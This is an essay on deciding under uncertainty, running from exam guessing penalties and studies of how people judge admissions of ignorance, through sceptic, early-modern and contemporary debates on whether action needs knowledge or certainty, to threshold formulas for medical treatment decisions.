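In an exam, the marking scheme determines whether it pays to admit ignorance. Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong answer loses *k* marks, and "don't know" earns 0. A student whose confidence in her best answer is *p* will gain 1 mark with probability *p* and lose *k* marks with probability 1 − *p*. Her expected score from answering is therefore

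*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

She should answer if this is greater than 0, the score for "don't know". Multiplying out gives *p* − *k* + *kp* > 0, so *p*(1 + *k*) > *k*, and therefore

*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

| Marks lost for a wrong answer (*k*) | Answer only if confidence exceeds | Expected score from answering at 60% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a student should answer every question, even if she has no idea, because a guess can gain marks and cannot lose any. An examiner who marks this way can't fairly complain that students bluff. If a right answer gains one mark and a wrong answer loses three, a student who is 60% confident should say that she doesn't know, even though her answer is more likely to be right than wrong.

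The SAT, an American university entrance test, used to deduct a quarter of a mark for a wrong answer to a question with five options. Under this rule, students should have answered whenever their confidence was above 0.2, the chance of picking the right option at random. A blind guess therefore gained nothing on average, but a student who could rule out even one option should have guessed among the rest. The SAT dropped the penalty in 2016.

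The rule assumes that a student wants the highest expected score. A student who will pass if she loses no more marks has a reason to stop answering, even if she is 80% sure of the next answer. A student who needs two more marks to pass and has two questions left should guess at both, however unsure she is.

It also assumes that students know how confident they should be and are willing to act on it. Suppose two students face 50 questions, lose one mark for each wrong answer, and have a 60% chance of being right on every question. The first answers them all and can expect 30 right and 20 wrong, for a score of 10. The second dislikes losing marks, leaves everything blank and scores 0. They know the same amount, so their scores differ only because of their attitudes to risk.

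There is good evidence that penalties for wrong answers make people skip more questions in real exams, and that this affects women more than men. In a 2014 experiment by the economist Katherine Baldiga, people answered history questions from practice SAT tests. When they lost marks for wrong answers, women skipped more questions than men who knew as much, and their scores suffered. There was no such gap without the penalty. Chile provided a much larger test when it removed the penalty from its national university entrance exam. Katherine Coffman (formerly Baldiga) and David Klinowski reported in 2020 that the change reduced the gender gap in skipped questions by 70%. It also narrowed the gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates.

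A penalty discourages guessing but introduces a bias of its own, so examiners have to decide which problem is worse. For university entrance, removing the penalty seems fairer, because random guesses add noise to everyone's score, whereas the penalty lowers one group's scores more than another's. A penalty makes more sense in a test of whether a pharmacist can recognise when to look up a dose, because willingness to say "I don't know" is part of what the examiner wants to measure.

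Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a more complicated scheme in which students answer every question, rather than leaving some blank, and say how certain they are. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks at low, medium or high certainty, and a wrong answer loses 0, 2 or 6. At confidence *p*, the expected scores are *p*, 4*p* − 2 and 9*p* − 6, so a student does best to choose "medium" when her confidence is above 2/3 and "high" when it is above 0.8. A cautious student who is 60% confident can choose "low" and expect 0.6 of a mark, rather than the 0 she would get for a blank. If she is too cautious to choose "high" when she should, she loses some marks, but far fewer than she would by not answering.

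A student with poor calibration can lose many marks under this system. If she chooses "high" for answers that are right only half the time, she loses an average of 1.5 marks on each, whereas choosing "low" would have gained her an average of half a mark. That is harsh if the exam is meant to test only knowledge, but it gives students a reason to learn how far to trust their own confidence.

### How listeners treat "I don't know"

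Outside exams, the reward for an answer often comes from the people who hear it. If they think less of anyone who admits ignorance, bluffing will be tempting. In *The better part of not knowing*, Kominsky, Langthorne and Keil (2015) used questions nobody could answer, such as the exact number of leaves on all the trees in Yellowstone National Park. Adults and American schoolchildren read replies from two self-described experts and had to pick the better one. One expert gave an exact number, and the other said "I don't know because it is not possible to answer that question precisely".

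| | Picked the expert who said "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| Kindergarten | 28% |
| First grade | 27% |
| Second and third grade | 47% |
| Fourth to sixth grade | 74% |
| Adults | 90% |

In a second experiment, participants first rated how hard it would be to find the answers to slightly narrower versions of the questions. Even five- and six-year-olds rated the unanswerable ones as harder than ordinary ones, such as how many keys a piano has. Yet about three-quarters of the time, they then picked the expert who gave a number no one could know. They seem to have noticed the difficulty without seeing that it counted against the person who claimed to know.

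*Children's understanding of when a person's confidence and hesitancy is a cue* found that by about five, children consider whether a speaker's confidence has been justified in the past, rather than always trusting confident speakers. It also notes a weakness in both this experiment and the one on unanswerable questions. Because the children had to choose between two speakers, the results can't show whether those who made the adult choice admired the hesitant speaker or merely distrusted the overconfident one.

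The result for adults is encouraging but limited. The expert who said "I don't know" gave a reason, and Kominsky and colleagues doubt that a bare "I don't know" would have made anyone sound like an expert. The unanswerable questions were also extreme. When someone could plausibly know the answer, participants of all ages usually chose the expert who gave a number, about 90% of the time overall. They were right to, because the other expert had wrongly said that the question was impossible to answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the most common case, in which a speaker admits not knowing something that somebody else could find out.

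Listeners also want to learn something, and a speaker who takes no risks may not teach them much. In an experiment from *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character told children only things that had to be true, while another made informative statements that they could not check. By the age of five, children consistently preferred to learn from the second character. This preference gives speakers a reason to say more than they know.

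However, when people are known to be ignorant, others tend to reject their answers. Vaz and Mata (2022), in *Failing to ignore the ignorant*, showed 101 people history questions with two possible answers, along with the choice of someone who was either an expert in history or completely ignorant of it. Participants agreed with the expert on about 8 questions out of 10, but with the ignorant person on only 4.4. Someone who knows nothing should be right about half the time when there are two options, so their answer is no reason to choose the other one.

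In another of these experiments, students had to estimate how many of ten two-option questions about art and culture an ignorant person would get right. They said 2.75 on average, when blind guessing would give 5. The error was smaller in a different group, who estimated how an ignorant person would do on ten art history questions without seeing the whole list. Their average was 4.0, and just over half of them correctly said 5. When the person was guessing coin tosses instead, the same group's average was 4.6. The low estimates for art history may therefore come partly from a general pessimism about guessing and partly from a belief that ignorance leads people to the wrong answer.

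That belief is sometimes correct. The wrong answer to a trick question is the tempting one, so people who know a little may do worse than chance. The belief is much less plausible when the question is whether Rome was founded in 753 or 743 BC.

These experiments studied only people who answered without knowing. Still, they suggest that speakers gain little from a guess when listeners know it is one, since listeners may trust it less than they should. A speaker who hides his ignorance can do better, at least until someone checks. A colleague who firmly tells a driver "the bridge is closed" will probably sound more useful than one who says "I don't know, but the authority's phone line opens at eight", although the second has given her a way to find out.

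Vaz and Mata suggest that people may make the same mistake about themselves, and skip exam questions because they overestimate their chance of being wrong. Suppose a two-option question gives one mark for a right answer and takes away half a mark for a wrong one. Answering then gains marks on average if the chance of being right is above 1/3. A student who put her chance at 27.5% would leave the question blank, although she would gain a quarter of a mark on average by tossing a coin.

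## Whether action requires certainty or knowledge

A driver who admits she doesn't know whether the bridge is closed still has to get to work. Ancient critics of scepticism argued that people who admitted ignorance about everything couldn't act at all. Few now argue this, but philosophers still disagree about whether a person should act only on claims she knows, or only on claims that are certain.

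### The inaction objection

The Stoics, a school that Zeno founded in Athens around 300 BCE, held that people receive impressions, such as the impression that a door is open, and then either assent to them or don't. Assenting to an impression means taking it to be true. They thought a wise person assents only to impressions that could not be false.

The Stoics held that a wise person accepts only impressions that could not be false. Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy in the third century BCE, argued that there are no such impressions. However clearly someone sees an egg, another egg could look exactly the same, so she could always mistake one for the other. If he was right, the Stoics' rule would require a wise person to suspend judgment about everything.

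The Stoics answered that nobody could live that way. Their argument, whose assumptions about impressions and assent appear in *Scepticism and action* (2010), runs like this:

1. People act only if they assent to an impression about what to do.
2. Someone who suspends judgment about everything never assents to an impression.
3. So someone who suspends judgment about everything cannot act.

Sceptics ate, walked and argued, so if the objection works, they were not really suspending judgment. The Greek writer Plutarch, who sympathised with the Academy, says in *Adversus Coloten* that the Stoics used the objection as a Gorgon (a monster whose face turned people to stone) to frighten off their critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arcesilaus* (2005) describes this objection alongside a milder version, in which the Stoics granted that a sceptic might move about but denied that a sceptic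 could live well, because living well requires knowing what is good and bad.

Arcesilaus answered the first version by denying premise 1. The Stoics themselves thought that animals act without assenting to anything, as when a dog sees food and goes to it. If an impression is enough to move a dog, it could be enough to move a person, and adding a belief that the food really is good only creates a chance of error. Colotes, a follower of Epicurus, asked why a sceptic who wants a bath doesn't walk up a mountain instead, or head for the wall rather than the door. Plutarch replies in *Adversus Coloten* that the sceptic heads for what looks to him like the door. The Stoics could object that this explains instinct and habit, but not choices for which people are responsible.

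Arcesilaus replied to the second version that a person can be guided by what is "reasonable". He argued that a good life depends on practical wisdom, which leads to right actions, and that a right action is one that has a reasonable defence once it is done. So a wise person who follows what is reasonable will act rightly without having to assent to anything. For example, a driver who leaves early because the bridge may be closed can defend that choice afterwards, even if the bridge turns out to be open.

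Arcesilaus took almost all of this from the Stoics, so he may only have been showing them that their own theory left room for the sceptic. The word "reasonable" was also a problem for him, because the Stoics used it for actions that fit a wise person's knowledge of good and bad, and he had just argued that there is no such knowledge. But nobody has to use the word in the Stoics' sense, and the driver's defence is good in the ordinary sense.

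Carneades, who led the Academy in the following century, explained in more detail how to act on an impression that might be false. He said that people can follow "persuasive" impressions and test them as far as the situation allows. Aklan (2020), in *The Snake and Rope Analogy*, notes that ancient tradition credits him with the example of a rope that looks like a snake. In the sceptic Sextus Empiricus's version, a man sees a coil of rope in a dark room, takes it for a snake and jumps over it. He turns back to look and sees that it isn't moving, so it may be a rope, but snakes also lie still when they are cold. He prods it with a stick, and when it still doesn't move, he concludes that it is a rope.

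Each check should make the man in the dark room more confident, though none could rule out every mistake. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), how many checks to make depends on the time available and the importance of the matter. Sextus compares this with questioning one witness about a small matter and several about a serious one. He also describes a man running from his enemies who suspects that some of them are hiding in a ditch. This man should keep away from the ditch without going to check. Similarly, the man in the dark room was right to jump before he looked closely, even though there was no snake.

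Carneades defended two accounts of what such people are doing. In one, they follow a persuasive impression without assenting to it. In the other, they assent to it while admitting that they may be wrong. Scholars disagree about whether by "persuasive" he meant merely convincing or probably true, a question Obdrzalek (2006) discusses in *Living in Doubt*. "Probably true" makes better sense of the example, because prodding the rope has little point unless the result makes one answer more likely to be true.

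Sextus belonged to a different group of sceptics, the Pyrrhonists, who relied on appearances and custom. He names four guides: perception and thought, feelings such as hunger, laws and customs, and the skills people learn for their work. EBSCO's *Outlines of Pyrrhonism by Sextus Empiricus* gives the example that when sceptics seem to be hungry, they eat. They don't need a theory of whether food is truly good. Following these guides works for routine decisions but helps little with unusual ones. Critics asked what a sceptic would do if a tyrant ordered him to commit a terrible act. Sextus replied that he would follow the laws and habits he had grown up with. This is reassuring only if those laws and habits are good.

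Pineda Pérez divides the Academy's replies into those that show people can act without assent and those that show they can deliberate without infallible impressions. How good the first kind is depends on what "assent" means. If someone assents to "that is the door" just by walking towards it, premise 1 may be true, but then sceptics regularly assent too, and only meant to withhold something stronger. If assenting means reaching a settled judgment, premise 1 is false, because the man jumped before he had reached one. The objection works only if "assent" means the same thing in both premises, and neither meaning makes both premises true of a real sceptic.

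The driver's position is also much easier than the ancient sceptic's. She suspends judgment about whether the bridge is closed, but she can reason from what she knows about where both roads lead, how long the detour takes and when her meeting starts.

### Probability as a guide

René Descartes planned to doubt everything he could, but he had to go on living in the meantime. In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637) he adopted some provisional rules, one of which was to stick to his decisions. He says travellers lost in a forest should walk as straight as they can in one direction, rather than wander about or stay where they are. They should keep to that direction even if they chose it at random, unless they find a strong reason to change. They may not end up where they wanted, but they will probably be better off than in the middle of the forest.

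Descartes's lost travellers don't know which direction is best, but they have good reason to think that walking straight is a good policy. Any straight line eventually leads out of a forest, whereas someone who changes direction at every doubt may go round in circles. Descartes adds that when people can't tell which opinion is true, they should follow the most probable one. If none is more probable than the others, they should choose one and then treat it as certain for practical purposes. He allows travellers to change direction for a strong reason, such as a signpost, which it would be risky to ignore.

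John Locke's *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) mocks people who demand certainty before acting. Someone who will not eat until he has proof that the food will nourish him, or stir until he knows infallibly that his business will succeed, can do little except "sit still and perish". Sitting still is also a choice with no guarantee of success, so requiring certainty of success before any choice would usually rule out waiting along with everything else.

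Joseph Butler, an English bishop, wrote in *The Analogy of Religion* (1736) that an infinite mind would have no use for probability, because it would see every truth for what it is, but that for human beings "probability is the very guide of life". He added that in important matters a person would seem mad if he refused to act on an even chance, or on much less. A patient with a fatal illness may reasonably try a treatment that works for one person in ten, even though she doesn't know, and shouldn't believe, that it will work for her. How low the chance can be depends on what she stands to gain and lose.

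### Belief on evidence and choices that cannot wait

In *The Ethics of Belief*, the mathematician William Clifford argues that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. He describes a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship full of emigrants. Instead of paying for an inspection, the owner talks himself into believing that the ship is sound, and it sinks with everyone aboard. Clifford says the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely, because he had no right to his belief. He makes no exception for people who say they are too busy to study the evidence.

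Clifford writes that in many cases it is "our duty to act upon probabilities" even though the evidence doesn't justify belief. He reasons that people often get the missing evidence by acting and seeing what happens. For example, an engineer who isn't sure that a repair will hold may have to test it to find out.

This reason is too narrow. Someone in a burning building tries the door that is more likely to be unlocked because staying would be worse, not to collect evidence for later. But Clifford is right that belief and action need separate rules. He also agrees that a shipowner who is "perfectly certain" of his ship should still have it examined before trusting other people's lives to it. He adds a good reason not to form the belief too early, which is that people who are already convinced, or want to be, investigate less fairly than people in doubt.

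William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that some questions can't wait for evidence. He meant choices between beliefs that are live (both appeal to the person), momentous, and forced (the person can't avoid choosing). When evidence can't settle such a choice, James thinks people may let their feelings decide. Someone who always waits for sufficient evidence gives up the chance of believing some truths in order to avoid errors, and James regards that as an emotional preference too. He ends with the judge Fitzjames Stephen's image of travellers on a mountain pass in a snowstorm, who will freeze if they stand still and fall to their deaths if they take the wrong path.

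The travellers have to move, but they don't have to believe they have chosen the right path. One of them can take the left path because she thinks it has a 60% chance of being right, and Clifford would not object. James's argument is stronger when a belief helps to make itself true. In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, he describes a climber who has to leap across a gap and is more likely to succeed if he is confident. If confidence raises his chance from 50% to 80%, he has a practical reason to become confident, even though his evidence would never justify complete confidence. Most claims aren't like this; the driver's confidence, for example, doesn't affect whether the bridge is open.

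### Acting only on what one knows

Modern decision theory largely follows Butler, since its rule is to weigh possible results by their probabilities, with no mention of knowledge. Hawthorne and Stanley, in *Knowledge and Action*, think this leaves something out. In their first example, Hannah has a restaurant reservation and follows a hunch down the wrong street instead of asking for directions. Her friend can naturally complain that Hannah shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there.

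Hawthorne and Stanley propose that people should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. One of their examples is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a first prize of $5,000. A stranger offers a ticket owner a cent for his ticket, and the owner reasons: "I will lose, so the ticket will get me nothing, so I should take the cent." The premise that he will lose is almost certainly true, but the reasoning is absurd, because the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. Hawthorne and Stanley say the reasoning fails because the owner doesn't know that he will lose.

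The rule concerns reasons, so a person can break it and still do the right thing. If the stranger offers five dollars for a ticket worth two dollars on average, the owner should probably sell, but not because "the ticket will lose". Likewise, a doctor may be right to perform a dangerous operation that is worth the risk, but should not reason that the patient will survive. A doctor who assumes this may not prepare for complications.

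Hawthorne and Stanley also defend the reverse of the rule. When the best option depends on whether a claim is true, anyone who knows the claim may use it as a reason. On their view, then, knowing such a claim is both necessary and sufficient for being permitted to rely on it.

The obvious objection to the first half is that people usually have to act without knowing which option is best, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out. Suppose Hannah is driving to a restaurant without a phone or map and comes to a fork in the road. She thinks the restaurant is probably to the left, so she should go left. Hawthorne and Stanley agree, but say her reason should be "it is probably to the left", which she may know, and not "it is to the left", which she doesn't. In the original story, she could easily have asked somebody, so "it is probably down here" was not a good enough reason to walk on.

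Brown's *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (2008) offers a different counterexample. A woman checks a railway timetable online and leaves her office in time for the 12.20 express. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced every timetable with last season's, which also happens to list an express at 12.20. Her belief is justified, but it is true only by luck, so many philosophers would deny that she knows it. Yet she seems right to rely on it.

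Hawthorne and Stanley's general answer to such cases implies that the woman breaks the rule but has an excellent excuse. Brown finds this unconvincing, because if the woman's partner learned about the hacker, he would see nothing wrong with her reasoning. Choosing between "permissible" and "impermissible but excusable" is hard here, and the distinction would not have helped the woman at noon, because she had checked the timetable and could not tell that she was in the unlucky case.

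Brown also doubts that everyday criticism supports the rule as much as it seems to. People say "you didn't know there would be a bus", but they also say "you weren't certain there would be a bus", which demands more than knowledge, and defend themselves with "the timetable said so", which claims less than knowledge. She compares such remarks to a cook's explanation that Alison gets the largest portion of stew because she is training for a marathon. It doesn't follow that only marathon runners may have the largest portion, or that they always should.

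### The surgeon and the patient's records

Brown's best-known example tests the other half of the rule. A surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. A student later sees her reading the records while the patient is under anaesthetic, and asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course she knows, but she shouldn't operate without checking, because removing the wrong kidney would be terrible.

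If the nurse is right, knowledge isn't always enough to act on. A surgeon who took "it is the left kidney" for granted would have no reason to check the records. She checks them because there is a small chance she is wrong, and checking takes only a minute.

Defenders of the knowledge rule can reply that the surgeon doesn't know, because the more that depends on a claim, the better a person's evidence must be for her to know it. The surgeon would have known at lunch which kidney it was, but she doesn't know when she is about to operate. This reply sounds odd, and it doesn't help when little is at stake. In another of Brown's cases, Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet that pays a million-millionth of a penny if she was and costs her £3 if she wasn't. She would be foolish to accept, but the risk of losing £3 is hardly a reason to say that she no longer knows where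 she was born.

Another defence is that the surgeon knows which kidney to remove and could rely on that knowledge, but that operating without checking would show a bad habit. Brown replies that the habit is dangerous only if mistakes could easily happen, and in that case the surgeon didn't know. This reply seems too quick, because a surgeon could be wrong once in 10,000 operations and still know, by ordinary standards, which kidney to remove in nearly all the others. Never checking would still be a bad habit, since a check takes little effort and the rare mistake is catastrophic. But this defence explains why she should check *despite* knowing, so accepting it means accepting most of Brown's point.

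Brown concludes that, depending on the situation, a person may need to know a claim before relying on it, or may need something less or more than knowledge. It is hard to say what sets the standard in each situation. One answer, from the philosopher Dustin Locke, is that a claim must be "practically certain", meaning that any remaining doubt makes no difference to the decision at hand. The surgeon's doubt matters because it gives her a reason to open the records.

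### Requiring certainty

Beddor, in *Certainty in Action*, argues that the standard for relying on a claim is always certainty, in the sense that depends on evidence rather than on how sure a person feels. On his account, someone who reasons "the shop is open, so I'll go" takes it for granted that the shop is open. If she has any doubt, even one chance in 10,000, she is relying on a different claim, such as "the shop is almost certainly open". So relying on a claim requires being certain of it, and is permissible only when the evidence allows that certainty.

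Beddor thinks that requiring only practical certainty is too lenient. In his example, Mindy has read the forecasts and gives snow a 1% chance. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $1,000,000 if it snows and costs her a penny if it doesn't. She should accept, since the bet is worth about $10,000 on average, and she would also accept if she were certain of snow. Because her doubt makes no difference to the decision, "it will snow" counts as practically certain, although she has good reason to think it false. She should take the bet because of the 1% chance and the size of the prize, not because it will snow.

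The mistaken premise would do no harm if Mindy used it only for the bet. But people tend to reuse their premises in later decisions, so she might also cancel a picnic. This supports Beddor's view, at least when a decision affects what a person believes afterward.

He also gives a case with tiny stakes. A survey offers a keychain to anyone who can pick out enough true statements. In one question, people choose between "Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*" and "either 1 = 1 or Boethius wrote *The Consolation of Philosophy*". Someone may know that both are true, but she should choose the second, which can't be false. So even a small prize can make a doubt worth avoiding if avoiding it has no downside.

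If hardly anything is certain, as Unger thought, Beddor's rule would forbid relying on almost any claim about the world. Beddor answers that what counts as certain depends on the context. "All the beer is gone" can be true at a party even if the shops are full of beer, because the speaker means the beer in the house. Similarly, "it is certain that the shop is open" can be true if the evidence rules out every possibility of error that is relevant at the time.

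Suppose a woman driving to the shop begins to wonder whether it closed early. That possibility is now relevant, so she can no longer rely on "the shop is open". She can still rely on "the shop is very likely open", which may be enough reason to keep driving. If a wasted trip would be long, she should phone first. In both cases, she can make a sensible decision using the weaker claim.

But if possibilities become relevant when people think of them, a person could stay certain by never thinking about mistakes. A careless surgeon who never considered that she might have the wrong kidney would be permitted to cut. Beddor says that attention is only one factor, and in this case the harm an error would do should count too. His rule then comes close to a test of whether the remaining doubt could matter to the decision. The two views would still give different verdicts about Mindy, but both would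 require the surgeon to check the records.

### Acting on a known probability

Fire insurance is hard to explain if action requires knowledge or certainty. A homeowner who buys it doesn't know that her house will burn down, and she probably believes that it won't. If she had to know that there would be a fire before she could act, she would have no reason to insure.

The rules do explain why the homeowner shouldn't refuse insurance on the grounds that there won't be a fire, since she doesn't know that either. Hawthorne and Stanley have a similar case, in which John stops paying for health insurance because he is healthy. His mother can fairly tell him that he doesn't know he won't fall ill. But this only rules out a bad reason for not insuring, and the homeowner also needs a good reason to pay.

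Hawthorne and Stanley would say that a homeowner who buys fire insurance knows something about the chances of a fire. She may know that a few homes like hers burn down every year and that she couldn't afford to rebuild. Knowing only that a fire is possible would not be enough, because a meteorite could also hit her car, and she doesn't buy separate cover for that. They make the same point about umbrellas. A sensible walker takes one because rain is likely enough to justify carrying it, not just because it could rain, and she might stay at home if she knew that it would.

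This seems to require anyone who acts on a probability to have beliefs about probabilities, which young children and animals may not have. Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the facts behind the probability can be a person's reason for acting instead. If three of the five people Hannah asked said the restaurant was to the left, she can turn left for that reason without thinking about chances.

Sarah Moss argues in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018) that a credence, or degree of confidence, can itself be knowledge. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that the bridge is closed need not have a further belief about the number 0.6. Like a belief, the credence can be well or badly founded, and it is knowledge if it meets the right conditions. If one driver arrives at 0.6 from years of records about closures in similar weather and another gets it from a horoscope, they are equally confident, but only the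 first can know that the bridge is probably closed. Moss can therefore allow people to act on probabilities while still criticising those who act on a hunch.

On her account, a driver can classify "the bridge is closed" as unknown but still know that it is probably closed, and act on that knowledge.

Sometimes people don't know the probability either. Nobody can say with much authority how likely an untested coin is to land heads, or how likely a new business is to succeed. If people had to know the probability before acting, they might also need the probability of that probability, and so on, and would never act. A requirement to act on knowledge is easier to accept if it covers only the facts a person has, such as "one neighbour told me so, and the detour takes ten minutes." A person can know these facts, though they may support only a rough choice.

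### Accepting a claim without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen offers another way to act without knowledge in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Cohen defines belief as a disposition to feel that a claim is true, which people can't adopt at will. They can, however, choose to accept a claim, which means adopting a policy of using it as a premise. For example, a defence lawyer may accept that her client is innocent when she prepares the case, whatever she believes.

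Michael Bratman, in *Practical Reasoning and Acceptance in a Context* (1992), adds that people can accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. He imagines someone planning building work who has only a range of estimates for its cost. To decide whether he can afford to do it all at once, the planner assumes the cost will be at the top of the range, because running out of money halfway would be a serious problem. He would name a lower figure if asked to bet on the final cost, even though his beliefs about it are the same in both cases.

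Bratman also describes a person who is equally confident that a chair and a tall ladder are in good condition, and would bet on either at the same odds. He takes the chair's condition for granted when he sits down, but doesn't take the ladder's for granted before climbing it. Similarly, the surgeon believes that the left kidney is the diseased one, and may well know it, but she doesn't accept it as a premise for operating until she has read the records.

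People can even accept claims they know to be false. Beddor mentions a case from Jie Gao (2017) of a scientist who uses Newton's laws in calculations, knowing that they are not exactly true. Beddor says the scientist is really relying on the claim that the laws are approximately true, which she knows. The builder's client could similarly say that he knows the work might cost that much, and that running out of money would be worse than doing it in stages. Acceptance may then be a useful shortcut for reasoning from what people know, because they don't have to go through all the possibilities again at every step.

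If people can accept a claim without believing it, Descartes's advice to treat a doubtful choice as certain looks more sensible. His lost travellers can accept that their direction is right while they are walking, without believing it. Carneades's wise person, who follows an impression without assenting to it, seems to do something similar. Acceptance also lets people who have suspended judgment on a claim use it as a premise in a limited way, although some philosophers say that suspending judgment commits them not to.

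An assumption may outlast its purpose. If the client tells his bank that the work will cost the top figure, the bank may mistake his cautious assumption for a forecast. After a few weeks, he may forget that he never believed it himself. It helps to record what an assumption is for and when to drop it. A driver who writes "Unknown whether bridge is closed. Assume closed when setting the alarm, phone at eight" will get up in time for the detour and won't tell her colleague that the bridge is closed.

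## How likely a claim must be before acting on it

If nobody answers the phone at eight, the driver must choose a road without knowing whether the bridge is closed. Doctors face choices like this every day, and much of the best work on how likely a claim must be before someone acts on it comes from medicine.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a patient may have a bacterial infection. The doctor has no further test to offer and must decide now whether to prescribe an antibiotic. She scores the four possible results for the patient from 0 to 10:

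| | Infected | Not infected |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 8 | 9 |
| Don't treat | 4 | 10 |

If the patient is infected, treatment gains 8 − 4 = 4 points. Call this benefit *B*. If the patient is not infected, treatment loses 10 − 9 = 1 point, because of side effects. Call this harm *H*. When the probability of infection is *p*, treatment gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *H* with probability 1 − *p*. Treating is therefore better on average if

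*pB* > (1 − *p*)*H*

Adding *pH* to both sides gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *H*, so the doctor should treat if

*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. For this patient it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. The rule for guessing in exams, *k* / (1 + *k*), is the same formula with a gain of 1 mark and a loss of *k*.

Suppose the doctor puts the probability of infection at 0.3. The patient probably isn't infected, but the doctor should still treat. Among 100 patients like this one, 30 are infected and gain 4 points each from the antibiotic, or 120 in total. The other 70 get only side effects and lose 1 point each. Treating all of them is therefore better than treating none by 50 points.

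Doing nothing needs a justification just as treatment does, because it also has an expected result. For this patient, the expected result is 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.2 without treatment and 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.7 with it. If a doctor refuses to treat until an infection is more likely than not, patients like this one will do half a point worse on average.

The claim "the patient has a bacterial infection" is still unknown, and probably false, even after the doctor prescribes the antibiotic. The doctor should therefore record "possible bacterial infection, about 30% likely" rather than "bacterial infection". The patient's recovery wouldn't confirm the claim, since someone with a passing virus would probably have recovered too.

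### How the stakes change the threshold

Only the ratio of *B* to *H* matters, and it can put the threshold almost anywhere:

| Gain if the claim is true (*B*) | Loss if it is false (*H*) | Act if the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.99 |

Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023), in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, give examples of a low and a high threshold for treatment. Malaria can kill quickly, so a doctor may treat it even when it is not very probable. Chemotherapy is so toxic that a doctor will want to be nearly certain that a spot on a patient's lung is cancer before starting it.

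Most drivers can measure the stakes in minutes. Suppose the detour takes 10 minutes longer than the bridge when the bridge is open. If the bridge is closed, driving to the river and turning back takes 30 minutes longer than choosing the detour at the start. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 30), or 0.25. The driver should therefore take the detour after hearing her neighbour's rumour, when the probability of closure is 0.6, but not after finding no closure on the authority's website, when it is 0.09. For an ambulance with a patient on board, being turned back at the river might be 19 times as bad as an unnecessary detour. The threshold would then be 0.05, so the ambulance should take the detour in both cases.

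In *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) find the same structure in lending, fraud detection and decisions about releasing people before trial. A bank that makes £10 when a customer repays a loan and loses £90 when the customer defaults should lend only if the probability of repayment is above 0.9. The paper also cites an American guideline under which doctors consider preventive drugs for women whose five-year risk of invasive breast cancer is above 1.66%. A woman just above that threshold has a 98% chance of staying free of the disease for those five years without the drug.

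Few people can score a rash and a kidney infection on a single scale. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From Pre-test and Post-test Probabilities to Medical Decision Making*, avoid this by turning the rule round. Dividing both sides of *pB* > (1 − *p*)*H* by *pH* gives

*B* / *H* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

To justify treatment when the probability of infection is 0.2, failing to treat an infected patient must be more than 4 times as bad as treating a healthy one. The main example is a healthy woman of 35 with bacteria in her urine, no symptoms and about a 6% chance of developing them. She and her doctor only have to ask whether leaving her untreated would be at least 16 times as bad as giving her antibiotics she doesn't need. People can often answer that without putting a number on either harm.

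Another way to get the weights is to ask a group. Jacobs and colleagues asked postgraduate students, most of them doctors, to list the harms of both possible mistakes and divide 100 points among them. The points given to the harms of acting wrongly are the threshold, as a percentage. One class considered whether to move a patient with HIV to a more expensive second treatment when they couldn't be sure that the first had failed. They gave 24 points to switching unnecessarily and 76 to failing to switch, for a threshold of 24%. Reasonable people can put quite different numbers into the formula. Another class discussed the same decision and arrived at 46%, then 42% when they weighed the harms again.

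### Pauker and Kassirer's rule and its corrections

The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published this rule in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1975, writing the threshold in the equivalent form 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*). Weighing results by their probabilities was an old idea in economics, but they made it simple enough to use at the bedside. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi write in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes* that the rule assumes the patient either has one particular illness or doesn't, an effective treatment exists, and its benefit and harm are fixed amounts.

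Doctors can easily misapply the rule by attaching the probability to the wrong claim, as Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) show in *The threshold model revisited*. Their example is a drug that prevents blood clots in people who have already had one. In a trial, 7.1% of patients on a placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3% on the drug, so the drug prevented about 81% of new clots. It also raised the risk of bleeding by 4.8 percentage points. Suppose that a clot and a bleed are equally bad. If a doctor asks how probable "this patient has clotting disease" must be, and counts the benefit as 81% of a 7.1% risk, the threshold is

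0.048 / (0.812 × 0.071) ≈ 83%

This is far higher than any threshold doctors use. The calculation counts the new clot twice, first as the disease the patient may have and then as the harm that the drug may prevent. These patients have certainly had a clot already. What nobody knows is whether they will have another, and the threshold for that claim is

0.048 / 0.812 ≈ 5.9%

The correction is less drastic than it looks, because the original formula gives the same answer when the claim is "this patient will have another clot if untreated". If that claim is true, the drug prevents 0.812 of a clot on average and causes 0.048 of a bleed, so *B* is 0.764. If it is false, *H* is 0.048. *H* / (*H* + *B*) is therefore 0.048 / 0.812, as before. We need to state exactly which claim is unknown before asking how probable it must be.

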